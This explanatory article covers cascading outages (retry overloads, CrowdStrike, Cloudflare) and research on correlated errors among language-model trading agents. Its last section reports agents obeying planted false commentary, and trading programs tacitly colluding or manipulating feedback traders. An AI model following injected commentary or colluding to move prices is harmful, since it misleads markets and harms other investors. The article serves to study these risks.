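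When the server restarts, it can handle 1,000 tries a second, which is still more than the 700 new requests. But if it takes them in order of arrival, a new try must wait almost 17 seconds. By then the customer's program has given up, so the server is working at full speed on answers that nobody is waiting for. Every request continues to fail and produce two more tries, and the queue grows by 1,100 a second.

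| Stage | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total load | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outage | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Late in the outage | 700 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 0 |
| After the server restarts | 700 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 0 |

If the server had stopped for only one second, no request would have waited longer than two seconds. There would have been no retries, and the server would have cleared the 700 waiting requests in a little over two seconds.

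The extra load persists because of the retries and because the server spends time on tries that have expired. If it could discard expired tries instantly, it would complete 1,000 useful requests a second and soon catch up.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load at which a system is certain to recover once the trigger has gone:

stable load = normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest reduction in capacity)

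In the example, retries can at most triple the load and nothing reduces the server's capacity, so the two factors in the denominator are 3 and 1. The stable load is therefore 1,000 / (3 × 1), or about 333 requests a second. If the overload could also halve the server's capacity, the second factor would be 2 and the stable load would be about 167.

A system is vulnerable when its load is between the stable load and full capacity. It works normally, but a strong enough trigger can tip it into a metastable failure. Operators often accept this because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a fast store of recent answers, lets it support 3,000 requests a second because the cache handles 90% of them. If the cache fails at that load, the database suddenly receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

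### How small a difference can tip a real system

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. The client program waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. They temporarily cut the main server's processing power to trigger an overload.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal requests per second | Result |
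|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by roughly 90%, to 600 a second. The system had still not recovered when the run ended, more than seven minutes after the server regained its full processing power. If the loss of processing power had been one second shorter or two percentage points smaller, the disturbance would have been brief. Seeing a system survive many similar shocks would therefore tell an operator little about whether it would survive the next.

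Huang (2022) describes a search of more than 600 public incident reports to find out how often such failures happen in practice. The search found 21 probable cases, and one more from inside Twitter brought the total to 22 at 11 organisations. The list includes at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade, among them the one in December 2021. Outages on the list most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted three days.

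Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and engineers reduced the load directly in more than 55%. These shares may be too high, because the researchers used retries and load reduction as clues in deciding which failures were metastable. The sample also cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are, because companies mainly publish reports on serious outages, and many reports lacked the detail needed to classify them. But the failures did occur at more than one company and in more than one type of software.

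### Parts that stabilise themselves and disturb one another

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that this earlier work describes symptoms, mainly slow responses and failed requests, without explaining their cause. They attribute these symptoms to a cycle of parts in which each part disturbs the next while trying to return to normal. In the retry example, the client resends its request to get an answer, and the server works through its queue to reduce its backlog. Both actions are reasonable on their own, but together they keep the system from recovering.

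Their account also covers failures in which a system fluctuates instead of staying constantly overloaded. In one, at a large gaming company, a program managed a group of servers, and each active server was supposed to send it a regular signal. If the signal stopped, the program put that server to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became too busy to send their signals. The program put them to sleep almost immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake. By the time the replacements were running, there were again too few servers, so they too became overloaded and missed their signals. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

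AWS's health checks failed in a similar way. In both cases, an automatic test misclassified a temporary condition as a machine failure and removed useful machines, which made further problems more likely.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, within their mathematical model, a metastable failure cannot occur without such a cycle. A designer could therefore rule out such failures by checking how the parts in each pair affect each other. But the proof covers only the influences the designer includes in the model, and designers of load balancers rarely include temperature. The researchers mention an incident in which the air conditioning failed and a computer overheated. A program put the computer to sleep to cool it, but the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which overheated it again.

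### Limits on retries

Limiting how many times a program can try each request raises the stable load. In the example, a limit of two tries would raise it from 333 to 500 requests a second, which is still below the normal 700. Limiting the total number of retries works better. If retries could add no more than 20% to the number of new requests, the load could not exceed 840 requests a second, and the server would eventually work through its queue. With no limit, every failed try leads to another, so the loop gain is 1 and no load is certain to be safe.

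A strict limit on retries makes some requests fail that would have succeeded with one more try. Most faults are brief and affect few requests, and retries hide them from customers. The limit therefore causes a few extra errors on ordinary days but protects the system on rare bad ones.

Exponential back-off, in which a program waits longer after each failure, gives the server time to clear its queue. It ended the overload in a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, but customers waited longer for answers. Serving first tries before retries also ended the overload, without that delay. Waiting can cause other problems, as in October 2025, when the slow enactor fell behind because it kept waiting before retrying for the lock.

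Engineers who misunderstand an overload can make the next one worse. In 2014, some AWS storage servers overloaded a system they depended on with repeated requests, then stopped retrying and stopped serving customers. Engineers concluded that the servers should keep retrying. About a year later, DynamoDB had a similar outage in which its storage servers kept retrying. Spotify engineers responded to one such failure by recording more information about each failed request. In the next failure, the extra recording added work to every retry.

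### Load shedding and queue limits

Load shedding means refusing some requests so the system can complete the rest. In the retry example, the server needs to receive fewer than 1,000 tries a second for long enough to clear its queue. Operators could refuse most requests for a short time and then gradually accept more.

Limiting new requests turns away customers the system might have served. After AWS had restored all the server leases, many customers still could not start servers because of these limits. But some requests matter more than others. When Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, was short of capacity that morning, AWS held back Lambda's background jobs so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first.

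It can also be hard to tell how much load to shed. During a test at Twitter, engineers reduced the load on an important service three times. The share of successful requests kept falling even when the load was more than 20% below its level shortly before the overload. Unfinished jobs were filling the computers' memory, and managing that memory slowed the jobs further. Restarting the service ended the problem.

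A limit on the length of the queue sheds load automatically. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests a second, with a normal load of 5, a five-second wait before each retry and up to five retries. The load rose to 15 for ten minutes, then returned to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still overloaded half an hour later. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, so answers arrive before the five-second wait ends, whereas a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

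The shorter queue also has a drawback, because during a brief surge the server will refuse requests it could have answered a little late. After the outage, AWS planned to limit new work for its network-settings program based on the length of that program's queue.

Adding capacity avoids turning customers away, but the capacity may arrive too late. *RetryGuard* (2025) tested Lambda with DynamoDB using AWS's standard retry settings and found that Lambda adapted promptly to a surge, while DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to settle. DynamoDB also added more capacity than it needed, which raised its cost by about 20%, and the higher charges could continue for hours or days. Some failures would require an impractical amount of extra capacity. For example, if a cache that answers 99% of requests fails, the database behind it receives 100 times its usual load.

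### Limits on removing capacity

AWS also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose ten machines can each handle 100 requests a second and the load is 800. If faulty checks remove three, the other seven can handle only 700. The overloaded machines may then fail their own checks and be removed too, until none are left. A limit of two removals would leave eight machines, just enough for the load.

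But the rule would also apply when the checks were right. If three of the ten machines were really broken, one would stay in service and receive about an eighth of the requests. That is acceptable if the alternative is losing the whole service, but not if a broken machine does something worse than fail to answer, such as corrupting customers' data.

For cases like the gaming company's, Farahbakhsh and colleagues also suggest delaying each removal until the replacements are ready. The delay must be longer than the time a replacement needs to wake plus the time the managing program waits for a missing signal. If these are 60 and 10 seconds, the program should wait more than 70 seconds before putting a server to sleep. They proved that this works in a simplified model where servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough are active. Real servers may need longer to clear their queues.

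### Testing recovery and dividing the system

These remedies all require someone to know where a system is vulnerable. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, wrote in May 2025 that researchers had become much better at recognising and reproducing metastable failures but not yet at predicting them. They proposed searching thousands of settings with a fast mathematical model, checking the most worrying ones in slower simulations, and then testing the real service. AWS was already using their methods on some services. Five months later, the lease managers still collapsed in a situation for which AWS had no recovery procedure. AWS has since said it will add tests of how the lease managers recover.

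Another approach is to limit how much of the system one mistake can affect. AWS had been dividing DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers, but one address plan still covered all of Northern Virginia. Each cell will have its own address, planner and enactors, so a deleted plan should disconnect only one cell's customers. This is the looser coupling that Dulac and colleagues recommended, and it does not require engineers to foresee the particular fault. However, many customers must update their software before AWS can direct them to separate cells.

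## One faulty update on many machines: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Two other companies sent certain update files to nearly every machine at once, with nothing like AWS's cells to limit the damage from a mistake. On 19 July 2024, a file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare sent its own servers a file that many of them could not handle.

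### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor to detect and block attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer instead of just one program.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code by releasing new versions. Between versions, it sends out small files of detection rules, which the existing code reads and applies.

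CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor's code and its detection rules. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition listed 21 fields that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. A rule that checked the 21st field would make the sensor read past the end of the list in memory and crash Windows.

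For almost five months, no rule required the sensor to look up a 21st value. A rule can have a wildcard in a field, which matches any value, so the sensor doesn't need to look the value up. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the first four rules it sent to customers, in March and April. A program called the validator checked each new file before release, but it relied on the definition and checked files as if the sensor would supply 21 values.

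At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on a stress test from March, the validator's approval and the success of the earlier rules. That success was weak evidence because the earlier rules had not used the faulty part of the sensor.

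CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that were offline throughout that time were not affected, nor were those running macOS or Linux. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But these included computers at hospitals and airlines, so the disruption was large despite the small percentage.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. The sensor starts early when Windows boots so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. On an affected computer, it read the faulty file and crashed Windows at each restart, often before the computer could download a correction. Technicians therefore had to start many machines in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. At ten minutes each, 500 computers would take one technician more than 80 hours. By 29 July,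 ten days after the crash, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

About 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the features of the request that the model examines. Every five minutes, a program rebuilt this file from a database and sent it to all of Cloudflare's servers so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

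Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* how this file brought down much of the network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the database's permissions so that users could see details of some tables they could already use indirectly. The program that built the file requested a table's columns by the table's name, but did not specify which database. With the new permissions, it also listed matching columns from a second database.

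The resulting file had more than 200 features. The bot-detection software could accept at most 200, because it reserved a fixed amount of memory in advance to run faster. Cloudflare normally used about 60, so the limit seemed to leave plenty of room. (Prince describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.)

On servers with the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the software did not handle the resulting error and failed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. As a result, customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real visitors.

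ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the social network X among those affected. Someone who kept one of the two AI services as a backup for the other could have lost both.

### Why the engineers suspected an attack

Cloudflare was changing the permissions on one part of the database after another. Each new file was bad only if the program's query ran on a part that already had the new permissions. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again when a bad one did.

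The engineers thought this was very unusual for an internal error. It looked more like an attacker sending bursts of traffic, and Cloudflare's customers had recently faced several very large attacks. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down at the same time, although it runs entirely on other companies' equipment, so some of the engineers thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page. Eventually the whole database had the new permissions, every file was bad, and the network stopped recovering.

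Rolling out the database change gradually did not contain the damage, because any part of the database could supply the file for the entire network. Limiting a change to a few machines helps contain damage only if the spread of their output is limited too. The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find.

An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, but the engineers first focused on a storage service whose errors were only a symptom. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the program from sending new files, and by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, they had replaced the bad file with an older one.

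The shared fault also started cascades inside Cloudflare. The login page for the customer control panel relied on a Cloudflare tool that distinguishes people from bots. When that tool failed, many customers could not log in to change their settings. After the main repair, the backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the control panel until about 15:30, much as retries prolonged the overloads at AWS.

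### Releasing changes gradually

Both companies already used gradual rollouts to limit this kind of damage, but not for every kind of update. In a gradual rollout, a company installs a change on a few machines, checks that they still work, and then extends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let other customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for rule files. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a similar gap. New software went to employees, then to free customers, then to everyone else, and the system could automatically undo a release if something went wrong. Changes to settings, however, reached 90% of servers within seconds.

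Fast updates are useful against attackers, who change their methods quickly. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and extends each update to 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100% of them, waiting an hour between stages. If the update crashes machines within minutes, the company loses 100 machines instead of 10,000. But if the update blocks an attack already under way, 9,000 machines wait at least two hours for protection, and 5,000 of those wait three.

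The need to respond quickly contributed to another Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were releasing the main change gradually when they found that an internal testing tool did not support it. They turned off the tool with a setting that reached the whole network in seconds, which triggered a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older traffic software for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

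The engineers had used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, on a type of rule that nobody had used it on before. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still supports kill switches, because engineers need ways to change a system when it behaves unexpectedly.

A gradual rollout reveals only the faults that appear during the rollout. CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor in stages, but the mismatch went unnoticed because no rule yet used the 21st field. The July file, however, crashed computers soon after they received it, so sending it to a small group first and waiting a short time would probably have been enough to catch the fault. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for rule files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

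Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it now releases most changes to its settings gradually. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If it has no old one, the bot-detection service lets traffic through. This keeps websites available but may admit bots their owners wanted to block, so Cloudflare decides service by service whether to let traffic through or stop it.

### The deletions of 20 February 2026

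Before Cloudflare finished these improvements, another fault showed how much difference a slower spread can make. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their own internet prefixes. Staff had removed these prefixes by hand when customers wanted to stop, and engineers wrote a program to automate the removal as part of the effort to make changes safer. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program was supposed to request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion, but a mistake in the request returned all customers' prefixes. The program began deleting them at 17:56 UTC.

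The program worked through the list of 4,306 prefixes at about 22 a minute, so removing them all would have taken more than three hours. An engineer stopped it at 18:46, when about 1,100 had disappeared from the internet, and the other three quarters stayed online. The faulty settings of December had reached the whole network within seconds.

But this was not the kind of gradual rollout that Cloudflare was building, with automatic checks at each stage. That system did not yet cover these changes, so the outcome depended on how soon a person found the cause. Repairs also took much longer than the deletions. Cloudflare had restored about 800 prefixes by around 20:20, but the other 300 or so had also lost their settings on its servers, and engineers did not finish restoring them until 23:03. (Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline shows about an hour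 less.)

Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when prefixes disappear too quickly. A limit of 50 deletions an hour, for example, would have stopped this program in less than three minutes. It would also delay a large customer's intentional removal of 100 prefixes until someone approved it.

### The argument over software monoculture

When many machines run identical software, one flaw can affect all of them, although the software is also cheaper to secure and one patch can repair every copy. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the classic argument against such a "monoculture", a term borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. At the time, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States.

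Geer and colleagues accepted that spare machines protect against random faults, which rarely hit two machines at once, but spares with the same flaw can all fail together. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. They were mainly concerned with worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. A worm spreads as a cascade, unlike CrowdStrike's file, but both depend on many machines having the same weakness.

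Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the paper appeared. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that he felt vindicated three years later, when Microsoft decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. Scrambling code is an easy way to add diversity, but it would not prevent an outage in which every computer follows the same faulty rule.

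In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith argued that diversity costs money. Airlines limit the number of aircraft types they fly to save on purchases and maintenance, even though one design defect could then ground an entire fleet.

*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) criticises the argument against software monocultures that Schneier had helped to write seven years earlier. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and other protections. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Schneier also argued that experts can make one system safer than less experienced staff can make two. He thought that two systems provide little diversity, and that attackers can get into a network through a flaw in either.

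These objections are stronger against attacks than against faulty updates. Firewalls and other protections did not stop CrowdStrike's file, because the computers were set up to accept it. Having two systems also affects outages differently from attacks. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers, and each security product has a 2% chance each year of sending an update that crashes every computer using it. The table compares using one product with using two unrelated products that each protect half the computers.

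| | One product | Two products |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing exactly 500 computers | 0% | 3.92% |
| Yearly chance of losing all 1,000 | 2% | 0.04% |
| Average number lost per year | 20 | 20 |

The second product makes a complete failure 50 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that something will fail, and it does not reduce the average loss. This helps a hospital that can treat urgent patients with half its computers, but is worse if the main danger is theft of patient records, because a thief may need only one weak product to reach the records.

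The two products must also be separate in practice. Both versions of Cloudflare's traffic software failed in November because they used the same file, although in December only the older version had the bug. Limiting how many machines run the same operating system would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, which affected less than 1% of Windows computers. An organisation would learn more by checking whether all its essential machines take immediate updates from the same supplier.

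Gradual rollout provides some of the benefits of diversity at a lower cost, because different machines run different versions of the same product for a few hours. For most organisations, this is probably better than maintaining two products. A second product is easiest to justify where losing every machine at once would endanger lives and the staff know both products well enough to keep them secure.

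## AI models that make similar mistakes: experiments with simulated traders

A second security product protects an organisation only if it keeps working when the first one fails, and the same applies to AI agents built on different models. If a bank, a hedge fund and a broker each built trading agents on a model from a different company, the agents could still make the same mistakes at the same time, even though nobody had told them to act alike.

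### Shared errors across companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection of results, called Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The 71 models in the collection agreed 60% of the time on average. In a larger collection, with 349 models and usually ten answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

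Chance is a low standard for judging how often models make the same mistakes, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and people choose them too. If a question's official answer is mistaken, models that give the correct one will also be marked wrong together, and this would affect good models most. Comparing models with people is more informative. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

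Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. On Helm, two models from the same company shared errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than roughly five models in six) shared errors about 13 points more often than two average models. In the larger collection, sharing a company or a basic design added about 7 points each, and the same rise in accuracy added 5. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

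When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Anyone who used one of these models to check the other would have caught almost none of its mistakes. Kim and colleagues also had some models mark others' answers, and shared mistakes led the markers to overrate weaker models, especially those from the marker's own company.

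Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and sensible employers would agree to reject them. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on the other 19 employers to judge independently.

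### Why a shared error does not average out

A market price depends on the combined orders of many traders, so the traders' average error matters more than any one trader's. Suppose there are N agents with no bias toward erring high or low. Each agent's error has variance s², which is its average squared size. Let r be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

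The variance of the sum of the errors has two parts. The agents' own variances add up to Ns². Each agent's error also varies together with those of the N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1)rs². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N²:

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + rs²

The term (1 − r)s²/N shrinks as agents join, because their separate errors increasingly cancel. The term rs² does not contain N, so adding agents does not reduce it. Similarly, averaging the readings of a hundred thermometers on a sunny wall cancels most of their individual errors, but the average is still too high because the sun heats them all.

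Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated both quantities for trading decisions by language models. They found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor, rs², of 0.010, so r was about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance of the average error | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
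| 1,000 | 0.010011 | 0.000021 |
| No limit | 0.010 | 0 |

Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 1,000 lowers the variance of their average error by only about 10%, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. Averaging any number of these agents is no more accurate than averaging about two independent ones. With 1,000 agents, the typical size of the average error is about 22 times what it would be with independent errors.

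The researchers measured s² and r for these models. Their experiment could not have refuted the formula, which follows from algebra. They combined two to eight models at a time, and the row for 1,000 agents is based on the assumption that the average correlation would stay the same in a much larger population.

### How alike the trading decisions were

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

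They then separated each model's response to the price gap from the rest of its behaviour. If an asset worth $120 is trading at $100, buying it because of the $20 gap pushes the price towards its true value. They call the rest the non-corrective component, which includes buying still more because the price has been rising. They estimated it as the part of a model's trades that a straight-line relationship with the gap could not explain, and compared it across all 21 pairs of models.

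The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with a public ranking of chatbots, neither of which tests trading. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation in correlation using MMLU-Pro and 48% using the chatbot ranking. Coming from the same company had no detectable effect of its own.

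This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy, but the non-corrective component is not always an error. The researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so a sensible reaction to an analyst's opinion also counts as non-corrective. Better models may resemble one another partly because they understand the same scenario correctly. The sample is also effectively smaller than 21 pairs, because each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could affect the whole pattern.

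The evidence about companies is weaker still. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to show that the company makes no difference, and Kim and colleagues did find an effect with hundreds of models.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlation, although by their own mathematics it would still help somewhat. They divide the shared behaviour into a part common to agents built on one family of models and a part common to all agents, for example because they read the same news. If the agents are split equally among four unrelated families, the variance from the family part falls to a quarter, while the part common to all agents stays the same. In their simulated market, this common part came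 mainly from the agents' identical starting positions, so they ran out of cash or reached their holding limits at about the same time. An exchange or regulator that wanted agents to behave more independently would therefore have to consider their funding and sources of information as well as who built the models.

### Markets in which the agents had sound information

Agreement among traders can be useful. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. The AI agents saw the current and recent prices, their own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the traders' average net order.

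In each market, all the AI agents used the same model, either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The researchers varied the proportion of AI agents and ran each set-up five times. With all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as AI agents replaced random traders.

Models that responded more strongly to a gap priced the asset more accurately. When every trader was an AI agent, Gemini ordered about 1.51 units for each dollar of gap, and the price was wrong by $1.33 on average. Haiku ordered 1.25 units, with an average error of $1.69. Sonnet, which had the highest capability scores of the three, ordered 1.15 units and had the largest average error, $2.10.

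Stronger responses help only up to a point. Let G be the gap, λ the average order per dollar of gap, and δ the change in price caused by each unit of the average order. After one round, the remaining gap is

(1 − δλ)G

Suppose λ is 1.5 and δ is 0.4. A gap of $20 shrinks to $8 after one round and $3.20 after two. In a less liquid market, δ might be 1.5, which makes the factor in front of G −1.25. A price that was $20 too low then becomes $25 too high after one round and more than $31 too low after two. The agents are right about the asset's value every time, but they all correct the price at the same time and none allows for the others' orders.

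The values of δ here are invented, and real agents might trade more cautiously in such a market. But later runs of the experiments showed a hint of this problem, since volatility rose with the share of AI agents even when the information was sound and the average price was more accurate.

### Markets in which every agent read the same false commentary

In those later runs, Ross and colleagues added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read each round. In one version, the comments were ordinary and conflicting. In the other, all eight said the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that accepted this would treat an estimate of $120 as $96 or less, and would sell at $100 when it should buy.

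With the ordinary comments, AI agents again priced the asset better than random traders did, and every order they placed pushed the price towards its true value. With the false comments, the pricing error grew as the share of AI agents rose. When all the traders were AI agents, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price towards its true value fell to 68% for the Gemini agents, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which did worse than the 50% expected by chance.

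It is less clear how much of the damage came from all the agents reading the same commentary. They did so in both versions, so the experiment compared false comments with harmless ones. A better test would have told half the agents that the estimate was too high and the other half that it was too low, which should have made their errors largely cancel. The researchers did not run that version.

The false commentary was also extreme. Investors rarely see eight unanimous opinions with instructions attached, and these agents had no way to look for other evidence. But someone trying to manipulate a market could write this sort of commentary, and if many agents read the same feed, the manipulator has to corrupt only one source.

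Several other limits make the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers ran each set-up with commentary only three times, with one asset whose true value they controlled. Their simulated markets included none of the strongest current models. No market mixed models from different companies, so the correlation between different companies' models, which is the most original part of the study, never affected a price. More capable models might be more alike but also harder to fool, and the experiments cannot show which would matter more.

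Ross and colleagues cite the May 2010 crash as an example of algorithms failing together. The hedge fund losses of August 2007 are a closer precedent, because those funds had independently built similar portfolios, while the 2010 crash began with one unusually fast seller.

### Trading programs that profit from acting alike

A shared habit can also last because it is profitable. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on simulated speculators that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The speculators had information about an asset's value. They learned to respond to it only weakly instead of competing to trade on it, and this kept their profits above the competitive level. They did not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

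Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. One is the threat of punishment. If a program trades more aggressively, the others do the same, and everyone's profits fall until the first program holds back again. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage is not too large.

The other explanation, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", is that the programs share biases in how they learn. For example, a program might try trading aggressively, lose money through bad luck and never try again, so it never discovers that the strategy would usually have been profitable. If all the programs learn this way, they all hold back without any threat, even in an efficient market.

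A regulator looking for collusion would find no messages between the programs, and their owners would have no reason to correct a bias that makes them money. Other investors are worse off, because prices are less informative about the asset's value and the market is less liquid.

The result also weakens an older reason for confidence in markets. In 1993, Gode and Sunder showed that a market's rules can produce efficient trading even when individual traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that this argument assumes the traders' errors are independent.

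Newer work by Goldstein and Dou, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), suggests that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These investors, who may be people or programs, buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, which extends price moves that have already begun. If a speculator can start such a move and exit early, it profits from a feedback loop that other traders would want to weaken.

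### Warnings from central banks

Officials at two central banks have warned about similar behaviour. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said that agents might amplify volatility during market stress if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She thought regulators now have to ask not only whether each firm uses its own models well, but also whether anyone can observe and contain the combined behaviour of many firms' models.

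Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in February 2025 that agents directed to maximise profit "may converge on strategies to maximize returns", according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Says AI’s Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale* (2025). He returned to the subject in Milan on 16 November 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he described traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data and so respond alike to news. A flaw common to those models, or false information fed to them, could then disrupt a whole market. The commentary experiment by Ross and colleagues is a small version of the false-information case.

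The risk both officials described has mostly not materialized. Barr said few traders yet use generative AI to trade autonomously, and Breeden said trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for less risky work such as research, though she expected this might change quickly. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest financial stability report named AI as a salient risk, but the worries it lists are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a slowdown in their earnings, not trading agents that act alike.

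Central bankers often call this behaviour "herding", although agents can act alike without seeing one another's choices, as those in the scenario experiment did. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design make herding more likely. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank of England cited its testing when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

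Breeden suggested that the simulations could also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, or market-wide controls, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse. A halt would give people time to find and correct a false source, but if the agents read the same commentary when trading resumes, they will place the same orders again.

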